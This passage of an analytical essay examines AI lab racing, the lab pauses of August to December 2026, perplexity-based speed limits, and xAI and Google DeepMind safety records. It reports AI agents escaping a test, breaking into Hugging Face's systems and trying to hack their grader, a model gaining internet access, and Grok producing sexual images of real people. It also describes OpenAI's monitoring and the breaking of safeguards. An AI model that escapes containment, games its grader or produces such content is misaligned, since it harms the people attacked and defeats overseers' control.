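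Carlsmith also says that someone who thinks Anthropic does more harm than good should normally expect to add to the harm by working there, though her own work might reduce it. He believes that some safety researchers do good inside organisations he considers worse than Anthropic. This gives a particular person a reason to take a particular job, but it cannot justify the company, because a lab made up entirely of people offsetting its harm would have no reason to build the technology.

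His essay also addresses the two-lab example. Some philosophers argue that if all the racers reason alike, each should choose as if choosing for all of them, and so hold back. Carlsmith replies that some companies and countries, judging by what they say, would keep racing whatever the others did. Anthropic's choice cannot influence them through shared reasoning, so he does not think it should shut down alone. But he supports coordinated and enforced limits that would stop everyone from building superintelligence until people know much better how to do it safely.

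### What the critics reply

Zarkesh credits Anthropic with valuable safety research and sincere efforts to improve the industry, but finds its overall effect hard to defend. He thinks the company has sped up the race by pushing the frontier itself, by giving Chinese developers models to copy, and by pressing OpenAI and Google to focus on recursive self-improvement. He also thinks its hostile views of competitors and China have hindered cooperation. Amodei called for a slower pace in September, and by 5 November an outside group had found that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026).

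Other critics question how Anthropic uses the influence its lead brings. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, recalls that being at the frontier was supposed to help the company push for adequate rules in Washington. He argues that its draft bill was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act already before Congress, and might have made it harder than it is today to stop the release of a dangerous model.

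Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, replied that the draft left out some ideas because they were too new to put into legal language. He conceded that it needed improvement, including a clearer role for the states. He wrote that Anthropic wanted courts to be able to block a dangerous model quickly, but also wanted to guard this power against abuse. It had good reason to fear abuse after its year of disputes with the government. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) took the risk of abuse seriously but said officials should be able to take a model down first and argue in court afterwards, because some AI disasters cannot be undone. To Mowshowitz, the draft looked like a choice to put business interests first.

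A lab that thinks it is the most careful would want rules that leave it free to act, but so would an ordinary company protecting its profits. The bill therefore cannot show whether belief or money had more influence. It does show that being a frontier lab gives Anthropic interests that can conflict with the policies the company was meant to promote.

*Does Anthropic shorten timelines, by working on automatic AI research?* argues that racing to automate AI research makes sense only if Anthropic gets well ahead of more dangerous labs, which is unlikely when everyone else is racing too. It also predicts that a lab would find it awkward to move its capabilities researchers to safety work when the time came. Zarkesh reports that Anthropic has recently moved a substantial number of them, so this obstacle now seems smaller.

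*What could be more topical on the EAF* suggests that Anthropic's employees should ask, among other things, whether their leaders would keep a promise if doing so meant falling behind. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause even if other labs didn't, so employees have at least one reason to doubt it.

Mowshowitz supports export controls, which shows that he shares some of Amodei's concern about China, but he objected to what he called an "aggressively adversarial framing" in *On The Adolescence of Technology*. Armstrong and colleagues' model supports his objection, because in it less enmity always lowers the risk. Amodei could answer that an authoritarian government with the most powerful AI would be a terrible outcome. Anyone who thinks so has high enmity (*e*) because of their values, and goodwill between Californian companies will not change that. But this answer does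 not apply to enmity toward OpenAI or Google.

### Which premises decide the matter

Adding the race to the top to the two-lab example means assuming that Anthropic's influence makes whichever lab leads safer by *k* points. The risk when both labs race is then *p* + *d*/2 + *r* − *k*. If Anthropic left the frontier and its rival slowed down because it had nobody left to race, the risk would be *p* + *d*. Anthropic's presence therefore makes the world safer if *d*/2 + *k* is greater than *r*.

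Someone who distrusts the rival by 10 points will approve of Anthropic even if no other lab copies it, because 5 is more than 3. Someone who trusts both labs equally will approve only if Anthropic's influence cuts the risk by more than 3 points. Zarkesh seems to have moved from the first position towards the second. He now writes that the case for Anthropic doesn't have to depend on a pessimistic view of its competitors, because the company is in an extraordinary position to influence how AI develops.

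The answer also depends on whether the remaining labs would slow down if Anthropic left. If they would race just as hard, the risk without Anthropic is *p* + *d* + *r*, and any advantage in safety or influence is enough to justify its presence. Carlsmith takes this position, which is reasonable because OpenAI, Google, xAI and several Chinese developers would still be competing. His position is weaker if Anthropic makes the others race harder, as Zarkesh believes.

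Neither version justifies racing when the other labs are willing to hold back. If both labs held back and Anthropic stayed at the frontier, the risk would be *p* + *d*/2 − *k*, which is lower than the risk of racing by *r*. Amodei's strategy depends on Anthropic keeping level with its rivals, which it would still do if they all slowed down together. His argument is a good defence of refusing to stop alone, but it gives Anthropic no reason to refuse a joint slowdown that it can verify. Several labs have since called publicly for a slower pace, so this case is no longer purely theoretical.

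A developer that would race regardless limits how long such a slowdown could last, but does not rule it out. Constantin reports that in October, by Anthropic's account, the Chinese model GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws. That was about eight months after Anthropic first had models of this class. If the gap were eight months for every skill, the leading labs could stop together for six months and still be two months ahead. One skill is a poor measure of the whole gap, and the labs would need a much better estimate before relying on it. But if Zarkesh is right that Chinese developers advance partly by copying American models, they would have less to copy during a joint pause, so a six-month pause would shrink the lead by less than six months.

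## The pauses of August to December 2026

Between August and December 2026, frontier labs interrupted their work three times. OpenAI paused some training in August and more of it in September, and Anthropic postponed its next model in November. Each company acted alone, and OpenAI said both of its pauses were responses to failures of its own systems.

### OpenAI's two weeks in August

The first pause followed the July incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes a swarm of agents that attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the "grader" scoring their performance.

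On 18 August OpenAI said it had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the newest models it meant to release. Reinforcement learning is a later stage of training that rewards a model for outputs that score well. OpenAI also put its largest training run on hold, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that many other jobs stayed paused until engineers could move them to more secure environments, and that OpenAI moved safety work first. These pauses did not stop all of OpenAI's AI development.

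OpenAI used the time to tighten its monitoring. Classifiers now inspect a model's internal activity at every token (a word or piece of a word) and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators. The system should alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting a problem. If they cannot show within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they must pause the run, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI now requires proof that continuing is safe, which NASA did not require before the Challenger launch.

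The monitoring may eventually reduce OpenAI's output more than the pause. It adds about 20% to the computing needed for the work it covers, so the same chips do only about 83% as much of that work. If it covered a quarter of OpenAI's computing, the company would lose about 4% of its total output, or roughly two weeks' worth every year. OpenAI said it would not charge customers for the monitoring.

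Anthropic responded that its own guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Less than three weeks earlier, it had disclosed that its models had also broken into real systems during tests. In September, Amodei wrote that every frontier lab should act as if the Hugging Face incident "had happened to them". He described Anthropic's incidents as similar but less severe, so the company may have been right not to pause, or it may have overestimated how careful it was.

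### Eleven days in September

OpenAI paused work again on 20 September, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. This time it stopped both training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. In a November post, *Managing frontier AI risk*, the company said that frontier training now runs without live internet access and that a central system can cut off a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. It also introduced a review before researchers can pass a model to other staff, and another before release.

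Altman and Brockman later wrote that the September pause came "at a real competitive cost to OpenAI", as quoted in The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). They did not quantify it. If OpenAI had been three months ahead of a rival that kept working, the 11-day pause would have cut its lead by about an eighth.

Both pauses had an obvious trigger, and OpenAI used each to repair the weakness it had found. A company needs little shared conviction to do that, because another break-in could bring lawsuits and new regulation. Still, OpenAI chose to stop training when it could have made the repairs while training continued.

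### Why Amodei changed his mind about slowing down

In his September essay, Amodei argued that calls for a pause in 2023 made little sense because nobody knew what to do with the extra time. Models then could barely act on their own, and he compared using them to study dangerous AI with using bacteria to study human psychology. He thinks current models are capable enough for researchers to learn a great deal from them about what goes wrong.

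He gave two reasons for slowing down now. The first was that AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, and progress had accelerated sharply since about the summer. The second was the Hugging Face incident. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable but equally misaligned swarm could take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

Amodei's plan had three steps. Labs would let outside evaluators work inside them, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would then try to bring in authoritarian states. Anthropic committed only to the first step. Amodei wrote that a coordinated slowdown would let labs do safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". He was therefore asking for restraint that would leave Anthropic's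 position intact.

### Anthropic's delay in November

On 30 November Amodei announced steps that Anthropic would take without waiting for its competitors. It had postponed its next model's pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, by at least six weeks, from November to January. It also stopped the general release of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse, though customers kept the models they already had. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that more than 100 technical employees moved from teams that make models more capable to projects such as alignment.

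Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic had decided that its next generation of models required better security and alignment than the company had at the time. In a passage reproduced in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American labs are rarely more than a few months apart.

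Anthropic's delay is better evidence for the safety argument than either of OpenAI's pauses, because Anthropic had no accident to repair. It had also dropped its promise to pause alone nine months earlier, so no rule required the delay. But the six weeks may have cost the company less than they appear to, since it could use the spare chips for other research or for paying customers. Investors did not seem alarmed either. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, relays a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news.

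Anthropic also adopted a waiting period as an experiment. According to the commitment quoted in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), the company will wait 14 days after training a model that "advances the frontier of capabilities" before using it for research on making future models more capable. Other uses, including safety research, can start at once. Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, had earlier compared the race to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He now thinks the driver needs to stop and Amodei is only offering to slow to 85 km/h.

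In the same essay, Amodei proposed a law requiring every frontier lab to wait 60 to 90 days. Anthropic was thus willing to wait less than a quarter as long by itself as it would if its competitors had to wait too. Staff who want to slow down but fear losing the lead would favour this combination. Amodei still called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because an authoritarian state might build powerful AI first. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe nobody could build AI safely.

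### How a six-week delay shrinks to a few days

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group whose members include the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, tried to work out how much time these steps would gain. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) estimates that the pretraining delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days.

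The group uses a model of AI takeoff, in which better AI speeds up the research that produces the next AI. It compares when certain capabilities arrive with and without a given policy, and reports the median of a wide range of outcomes. The pretraining delay has little effect because the rest of Anthropic's research continues. Researchers can keep testing ideas on smaller models and start the big run in January with better methods. A lab would lose 2.5 days over the 42-day delay if its progress slowed by about 6%.

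Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect, which also depends on how much progress comes from large pretraining runs. If all of it did, a six-week delay would set progress back by the full 42 days. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues expect AI to advance very quickly in any case. Their *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) forecasts that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027 unless labs deliberately slow down a lot.

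A waiting period buys more time because it applies to each new model. The group's estimates for different measures are:

| Measure | Estimated median delay |
|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | 2 to 3 days to dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day wait throughout the takeoff | About 2 weeks to full automation of AI research; about 4 weeks to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
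| 60- to 90-day wait | About 2 months and 3.5 to 5 months respectively |
| 15% cap on computing for capabilities research, from January 2027 | Roughly a year to the "intelligence explosion" |

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) gives the last estimate, which is rougher than the others. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, ran the group's model separately and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. A lab keeps making progress while it waits because it can use its best model already in use, which is only slightly worse than the new one.

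Amodei wrote in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. By these estimates, the measures Anthropic adopted in November would buy about a month, even if the company kept the waiting period throughout the takeoff. Lifland wants labs to pause AI research as soon as possible while the United States negotiates an international slowdown. He thinks making superintelligence safe will take many years, far longer than America's lead over China. Amodei is more optimistic about what careful engineering can achieve, which largely explains their disagreement about the pause.

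### Perplexity as a speed limit

Labs that want to slow down together need a way to tell whether the others have slowed down. In the two-lab example, even moderately distrustful labs would hold back if each had evidence that the other was doing the same. On 22 November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed perplexity as a common measure of progress. Perplexity measures how well a language model predicts text.

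Perplexity describes how well a model predicts text it has not seen in training. For each token, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. If it gave the tokens that actually came next the probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, then

log-perplexity = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *n*

Suppose a model gave three successive tokens probabilities of 50%, 25% and 80%. Their product is 0.1, so its log-perplexity is −ln(0.1)/3, or about 0.77. Raising *e* to that power gives a perplexity of about 2.15. On average, the model's uncertainty was equivalent to a choice between slightly more than two equally likely options. Lower scores are better. Researchers also call log-perplexity the pretraining loss.

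OpenAI measures log-perplexity on a sample of its own code that it keeps out of training. GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, scored about 0.99, according to KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026). OpenAI's models began solving open mathematical problems at about 0.76, the Rupture Brief reports. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, perplexity fell only from 2.7 to 2.1 between the first ChatGPT and models that could do original mathematics.

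OpenAI published scores for 13 models. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) calculated that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. Six weeks at the newer rate bring as much improvement as almost ten months at the older one, so a short delay to pretraining may matter more now than it would have in 2024. The philosopher Toby Ord worried that the shape of the trend might be an artefact of measurement, and OpenAI acknowledged that its test sample was small.

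Pachocki proposed "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements". Labs would promise not to cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone. He acknowledged that scores are hard to compare across labs, do not correspond to particular dangers, and do not reflect progress made after pretraining, and that nobody knows how low they can go.

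*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) adds that a lab could cheat by making a capable model score badly. For example, a model that never writes the letter Z would give some real text a probability of zero, so its perplexity would be infinite even though it could still be brilliant at most tasks. An auditor would easily catch this trick but might miss a subtler one.

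Larsen and colleagues also worry about what happens when a limit ends. Researchers would keep inventing better training methods that they were not allowed to use on a large model. If a lab then broke the agreement, or a spy stole the methods, progress could jump almost to where it would have been without the limit. They still favour the proposal, provided that a reasonable third party judges compliance, because some extra time is better than none and labs could improve the standard later.

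### Anthropic's reply

OpenAI's figures gave its competitors a clearer view of its progress, and Pachocki said the company had hesitated before publishing them. Kokotajlo, a frequent critic of OpenAI, thanked it and said it had shared "More than Anthropic did!" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). Mowshowitz called on Anthropic and other labs to do the same.

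Four days later, Jared Kaplan published Anthropic's own curve. Kaplan (2026) wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that he was "eager to collaborate on shared measures for pacing", but that loss had drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Each lab measures loss on different data, so outsiders can compare the shapes of the two curves but not their heights.

Kaplan's more serious objection is that perplexity does not measure the effects of reinforcement learning. According to the Rupture Brief, OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later reasoning model o1 both had a loss of about 0.904, but GPT-4o scored 127 on a broader index of capability and o1 scored 142.5. Another reasoning model, o3, scored 149 with roughly the same loss, as Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*. A cap on pretraining alone would give labs a reason to do more reinforcement learning,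 which Anthropic warned "may be a more dangerous path". Models trained to maximise a score can learn to cheat, and the agents in the July incident tried to hack their grader.

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov tried to measure how much progress would continue under the cap. He estimated that capability at a given perplexity rises 52% as fast as the capability of the best open-weight models, with a 95% confidence interval of 35 to 75%. A cap on perplexity could therefore cut the speed of progress by about half at most. He doubts how well this estimate applies to the leading labs, which would shift more effort to reinforcement learning if they had to stop improving pretraining.

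*Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) summarises Kaplan's answer as saying that the brake would not work. Kaplan wrote, more mildly, that a complete system of limits would have to deal with the drawbacks. Larsen and colleagues also see a perplexity cap as one part of a larger agreement. They think a third party could easily make a shared test, which would remove the problem of comparison. Reinforcement learning would need its own limit.

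A lab may prefer limits on whatever its rivals do best, and outsiders cannot tell whether that influenced either proposal. But within two weeks, both labs had published data they normally keep secret. Zarkesh feared that distrust would stop labs from learning from one another, and this exchange is a small reason to hope it won't. It also supports Amodei's claim that one lab's good practice can push another to match it, although here OpenAI set the example and Anthropic followed.

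### What the labs have agreed

By early December, OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed that labs should limit the pace of progress, but they had no common limit. None of the three interruptions in 2026 was a coordinated pause, meaning one that two or more labs make conditional on one another. OpenAI stopped and resumed without requiring anything of Anthropic, and Anthropic did not make the postponement of its next model depend on what OpenAI did.

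The closest thing to a formal agreement is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which labs promised to establish standards and best practices for safety, according to a post by Altman that Mowshowitz quotes. Altman hopes that a discussion of perplexity will further those goals. Labs have not yet settled at what number they would stop, what milestone would let them continue, or who would decide.

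They also differ about how much they can do without the government. OpenAI wants mandatory national rules but says it will work with other frontier labs on voluntary standards "with or without government support". Amodei thinks some useful kinds of coordination are legally difficult without government help, presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals. In his second essay, he says that federal rules should mostly set a minimum that states could exceed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, strongly agrees with this.

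Verification is another gap. Altman and Brockman's essay on limits named no outside verifier or government overseer, according to the Rupture Brief, while Kaplan mentioned evaluators embedded in labs. A lab that scores itself on its own private code could reassure rivals that already trust it, but they need reassurance least.

### What caused the pauses

Incidents explain most of what OpenAI did, and they also helped change Amodei's mind. Anthropic's delay did not follow an incident at the company, but Amodei had given the Hugging Face break-in as one of his two reasons for wanting a slower pace. A frightening event at one lab can evidently influence another, even one that at first says it does not need to pause.

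Politics also mattered, because a company that has already adopted a milder version of a rule can lobby for it more convincingly. Amodei presented Anthropic's voluntary steps as evidence that it believed in the laws he was proposing. Competition seems to have determined how large the steps were more than whether Anthropic took them, as the difference between 14 days and 60 to 90 days shows.

The effect of staff belief is harder to isolate. More than 1,100 lab employees had signed the open letter on pacing in July, before any of the pauses, and Amodei named his plan after it. Axios observed that by August all the frontier companies were using the word "pacing". The employees therefore helped make slowing down a respectable aim. But there is no public account of staff demanding any of the three pauses or threatening to leave if their employer kept training, as OpenAI's staff did over Altman's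 dismissal.

Researchers' beliefs can also influence labs through recruitment. Amodei asks people who join Anthropic because of a particular safety practice to tell the companies they turned down. He says that once a few have done so, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice. Mowshowitz likes this but worries that applicants may praise a practice mainly to seem like a good cultural fit, which would mislead the other companies about its importance. If this works, concern about AI among researchers across the industry may matter more than how uniformly one lab's staff share it.

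OpenAI paused first, although its staff are less uniformly committed to safety than Anthropic's. The simplest explanation is that OpenAI had the worse accident, so the order of the pauses does not show that a weaker mission makes a lab more willing to stop. OpenAI's pause does show that a lab can stop without its staff agreeing as much as Anthropic's do, and Anthropic's response in August shows that a committed lab may decide it does not need to pause. Only Anthropic postponed a major training run without an accident of its own to fix.

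Anthropic's delay will be easier to judge in January. Amodei said the company needed better security and alignment before it could train the next model, and he set aside at least six weeks to improve them. If the work takes longer than that, Anthropic will have to either extend the delay or train the model before meeting its own standard. METR's staff inside the company may be able to tell the public which it did.

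## xAI and Google DeepMind: labs without a uniform safety mission

People who feared AI founded both OpenAI and Anthropic, so comparing those two labs cannot show how a lab behaves when its staff are not united by that fear. xAI and Google DeepMind are closer to that case. xAI has a strong mission, but safety is not the part of it that its staff share. Google DeepMind's founders worried about AI early on, but its owner makes most of its money from advertising.

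### xAI's idea of safety

In March 2023, Elon Musk registered xAI and signed an open letter asking labs to stop training their most powerful models for six months. He said xAI would be a safer alternative to OpenAI, according to Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026). The company's stated goal was to "understand the true nature of the universe". Musk reasoned that an AI devoted to the truth would want to keep humanity around because people are interesting. Anyone who accepts this theory may think limits on what a model can say are dangerous because they could teach it to be dishonest.

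xAI also prizes speed. By its own account, it built its first large data centre, in Memphis, in 122 days. Musk has warned about AI for longer than most of his rivals, so a founder can sincerely fear the technology and still build a lab that shows little restraint.

### The release of Grok 4

On 8 July 2025 Grok, which answers users publicly on Musk's social network X, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI had recently instructed it not to avoid politically incorrect claims. The company launched a new model, Grok 4, the next day and apologised for the posts later that week.

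xAI published no safety report with Grok 4. Samuel Marks of Anthropic called this "reckless" and said that other big labs at least tested their models and wrote up the results. He worked for a competitor, but so did the OpenAI researcher Boaz Barak, who made much the same complaint. An adviser to xAI replied that it had tested for dangerous capabilities, though outsiders could not see the results. xAI published a model card, a short report on a model's tests and limits, on 20 August, six weeks after the launch. Its finished risk framework appeared at the same time, more than three months after the company's own deadline.

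### What former xAI staff say

Devin Kim, an engineer who joined xAI in 2024 and soon rose to a leading position, sued the company in June 2026. He says xAI fired him in September 2025 for raising safety concerns, just before he was due to speak to its leaders about them. Kim blames Jimmy Ba, a co-founder who led the company's research and safety work, according to *X-odus* (Nolan, 2026). Kim says Ba ignored Musk's instructions to set up proper safety testing. His complaint cites Grok's comparison of itself to Hitler as proof that his worries were justified, according to *SpaceX上市前被起诉* (凤凰网科技, 2026).

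Two other former employees, who spoke anonymously to The Verge, blamed Musk, according to The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns*. One said many colleagues had become disillusioned with Grok's focus on sexual content and its lack of safety standards. The other said there was "zero safety whatsoever in the company" and that Musk saw safety measures as censorship. Futurism's *Safety Last* includes a remark that people survived at xAI by keeping quiet. The two former employees' accounts of what Musk wanted conflict with Kim's, and no court has tested any of these accounts. But all three say that staff who wanted more safety work could not get it.

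xAI's head of product safety and half of its founders had left by February 2026. Other senior staff had left by March, when xAI reportedly paused Macrohard, its project to automate office work (Fortune, 2026). Musk said the company was reorganising and that some people were suited only to the early stages of a company. Others were frustrated that Grok had not caught up with its rivals. The departures are therefore poor evidence of how many people objected on safety grounds.

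Musk answered the criticism in February by saying that "everyone's job is safety", as MEXC's *Everyone’s job is safety* (2026) reports. He dismissed separate safety teams as powerless departments that exist to reassure outsiders, and pointed out that Tesla and SpaceX manage without them. He is partly right, since NASA had safety offices and still lost the space shuttle Columbia. But xAI has no equivalent of the US Navy's safety officials, who can refuse approval.

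SpaceX is also a doubtful model. In 2023, Reuters documented at least 600 previously unreported injuries among its workers, including amputations and one death. Some employees blamed a lax safety culture and Musk's belief that the company urgently had to build humanity a refuge in space. SpaceX has defended its record and says it trains its staff extensively. If those employees are right, a mission to save humanity can make people careless even when the mission has nothing to do with AI.

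### Later incidents and newer safeguards

Around the start of 2026, users of X got Grok to produce sexualised images of real women and children. xAI restricted the feature in January after regulators in several countries objected. On 1 December New Mexico sued xAI, X, SpaceX and Musk personally, and accused the companies of ignoring years of warnings. According to MadRobot's *New Mexico sues Elon Musk himself* (2026), the state alleges that Grok has made sexual images of real children who live there. The defendants have yet to answer the allegations in court.

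The harm from these images is different from the catastrophes Anthropic worries about, but it's an easier test of restraint. Anyone could see the images and object to them without a theory of superintelligence, and xAI could have removed the feature without falling behind in research.

xAI may have done better on the more extreme dangers. It released Grok 4.7 in September 2026 with new safeguards and said the model had set records for blocking malicious requests about biology and hacking, according to Deutscher (2026), in *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades*. If the claim holds up, a lab can improve its safeguards without first acquiring a culture like Anthropic's. Competition for business customers could be enough.

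### DeepMind's attempt to stay independent

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010. In 2011, Legg said he considered AI the biggest risk of the century. When Google bought the company in 2014, the founders insisted on an ethics board and a ban on military use of their technology. Google never disclosed who sat on the board.

The founders then spent years negotiating for more autonomy. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in 2021 that they had proposed a legal structure like those non-profits use, because they thought no single company should control such powerful AI. Google refused. It was paying for DeepMind's researchers and computers, so the founders had little to bargain with except a threat to leave. OpenAI's directors had the legal authority DeepMind's founders wanted, but in 2023 they found they could not use it.

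That same year, after ChatGPT's success, Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI lab, and put Hassabis in charge of the combined lab. It now does basic science and safety research but also has to supply models for Google's products.

Hassabis has said he would support a pause if other labs joined. But the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a report card on AI companies, reports a gap between his public statements and Google's political conduct. One reviewer called the company "largely uncooperative on policy". A lab's leader can share the fear of catastrophe without controlling what the parent company does.

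### Google DeepMind's safety framework and late reports

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework defines "critical capability levels", the points at which a model could do severe harm without extra protection, and calls for tests that give a warning before a model reaches them. In the first version, the company said it would pause deployment or development, or take other steps to keep a model below the critical level, if the model set off a warning before the protections were ready. Later versions cover more dangers, including manipulation and models that resist control, but one of the index's reviewers judged that these versions had effectively voided the commitment to pause. The panel also found it unclear who at Google DeepMind could stop a release without its executives' consent.

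In March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, to the public without a safety report. It published a six-page model card 22 days later, which critics found short on detail. That August, 60 British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking its Seoul summit promise to be open about its testing. Google, which had called the March release experimental, replied that it was keeping its commitments.

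Google DeepMind was faster to publish a safety report than xAI, which took 42 days for Grok 4. However, a safety mission does not guarantee prompt reporting. OpenAI released its research agent Deep Research about three weeks before the safety report, and published no separate report for GPT-4.1 because it did not consider the model to be at the frontier.

### Protests over military work

In May 2024, about 200 Google DeepMind employees, roughly 5% of the division, signed a letter asking DeepMind to end its ties with military organisations. They were worried about Project Nimbus, a contract under which Google and Amazon supply cloud computing to the Israeli government. Google said the contract did not cover weapons or intelligence work. In August, *Time* reported that the signatories had received no meaningful response. By the organisers' count, Google had already dismissed about 50 employees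 elsewhere in the company after sit-ins against the same contract.

In February 2025 Google dropped its public pledge not to build AI for weapons or surveillance. Hassabis co-wrote the post announcing the change, which argued that democracies should lead in AI development. By April, about 300 of Google DeepMind's London staff were trying to join a trade union, partly because of military work, according to the *Financial Times*. Protests over Google's Pentagon deal in 2026 did not stop the deal.

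DeepMind's founders had made a ban on military use a condition of selling to Google, so staff had a clear promise to appeal to. The promise helped them little, because 200 or 300 people cannot threaten a company of Google's size. Their protests show that researchers will object to a use of AI even when they don't share a single mission.

### How the four labs score

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against large-scale risks from technology, published its latest index in July 2026. It compares nine companies on 37 indicators, such as whether outsiders test models before release and how well a company protects whistleblowers. Seven outside experts read the evidence and gave each company a letter grade in each of six domains, deciding for themselves how to weight the indicators within a domain. The institute averaged the experts' grades for each domain, then averaged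 the domains, counting an A as 4, a B as 3, a C as 2, a D as 1 and an F as 0.

| Domain | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | C+ | C+ | C+ | D- |
| Current harms | B- | C | C | F |
| Safety frameworks | B- | C+ | C | D |
| Existential safety | D+ | D+ | D | F |
| Governance and accountability | B | C | C- | F |
| Information sharing | B+ | B- | B- | D |
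| **Overall, July 2026** | **C+ (2.66)** | **C (2.28)** | **C (2.01)** | **F (0.65)** |
| Overall, December 2025 | C+ (2.67) | C+ (2.31) | C (2.08) | D (1.17) |

The December scores come from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025). In both editions, the four labs rank in the order expected if the safety argument is right, with Anthropic first and xAI last. But Google DeepMind scores much closer to OpenAI than to xAI, so a lab with mixed motives can score nearly as well as one that began with a safety mission.

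xAI lost almost half its score in seven months. The reviewers found "no evidence of a meaningful safety team" and no procedure that would stop a release if a model crossed one of the company's own danger thresholds. xAI also failed to return the institute's survey for the first time since the first edition, so some of the missing evidence may reflect poor disclosure.

### How much the grades depend on published policy

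Two of the six equally weighted domains, safety frameworks and information sharing, mostly concern what a company has written or said. If xAI published a framework that raised its grade in that domain from a D (1.0) to a B- (2.7), and changed nothing else, its overall score would rise by 1.7/6, or about 0.28. That is slightly more than the gap between OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and it would move xAI from seventh place to fifth.

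Anthropic's score is another sign of this limit. Between the two editions, the company dropped its promise to pause unilaterally, and one reviewer thought this had undermined safety frameworks "across the board". But its overall score fell by only 0.01. Improvements elsewhere may have offset the dropped promise, and the institute had also added two indicators and a reviewer, which could have affected the score.

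The Chinese companies Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud have published no safety framework, yet both finished above xAI, which has one. The reviewers failed xAI on current harms, a domain that covers test results and real incidents, because of the sexual images. For much of the rest of the assessment, the institute has to assume that companies' official reports are truthful. It also acknowledges that its method may undervalue safety culture, which is hard to observe.

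The index uses evidence collected up to 3 June 2026, so it covers Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms and its decision to withhold Mythos, but not the break-ins that Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that summer or the pauses that followed.

Google DeepMind's policies earned much better grades than xAI's, but both companies' models did poorly in a direct test of their safeguards. The research organisation FAR.AI measured how much an attacker would have to spend to get four models to help reliably with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), it reported that the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol held, while those on xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be broken for less than $300.

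FAR.AI's result fits the safety argument better than the index does, because it measures something the labs spent resources to build. But it covers only one model from each lab at one time, and the US government had been pressing Anthropic over Fable's safeguards the month before. A model can also look safe by refusing too much. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index that December to account for this. It tests both whether models refuse harmful requests and whether they still answer harmless ones.

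### Why the comparison cannot isolate culture

The four labs differ in almost everything else that could affect safety. Google's advertising profits can pay for safety research whether or not its models make money. xAI belongs to a company that Musk controls, so his opinion of safety teams matters more than one person's would at most firms. Grok also posts its answers and images on a social network, where the public sees failures immediately, while many of Anthropic's customers are businesses using Claude for programming. A lab with a model as good at hacking as Mythos also has more reason to build strong safeguards than a lab with less capable models. With only four labs and at least this many differences, a safety ranking can't show which difference explains the results.

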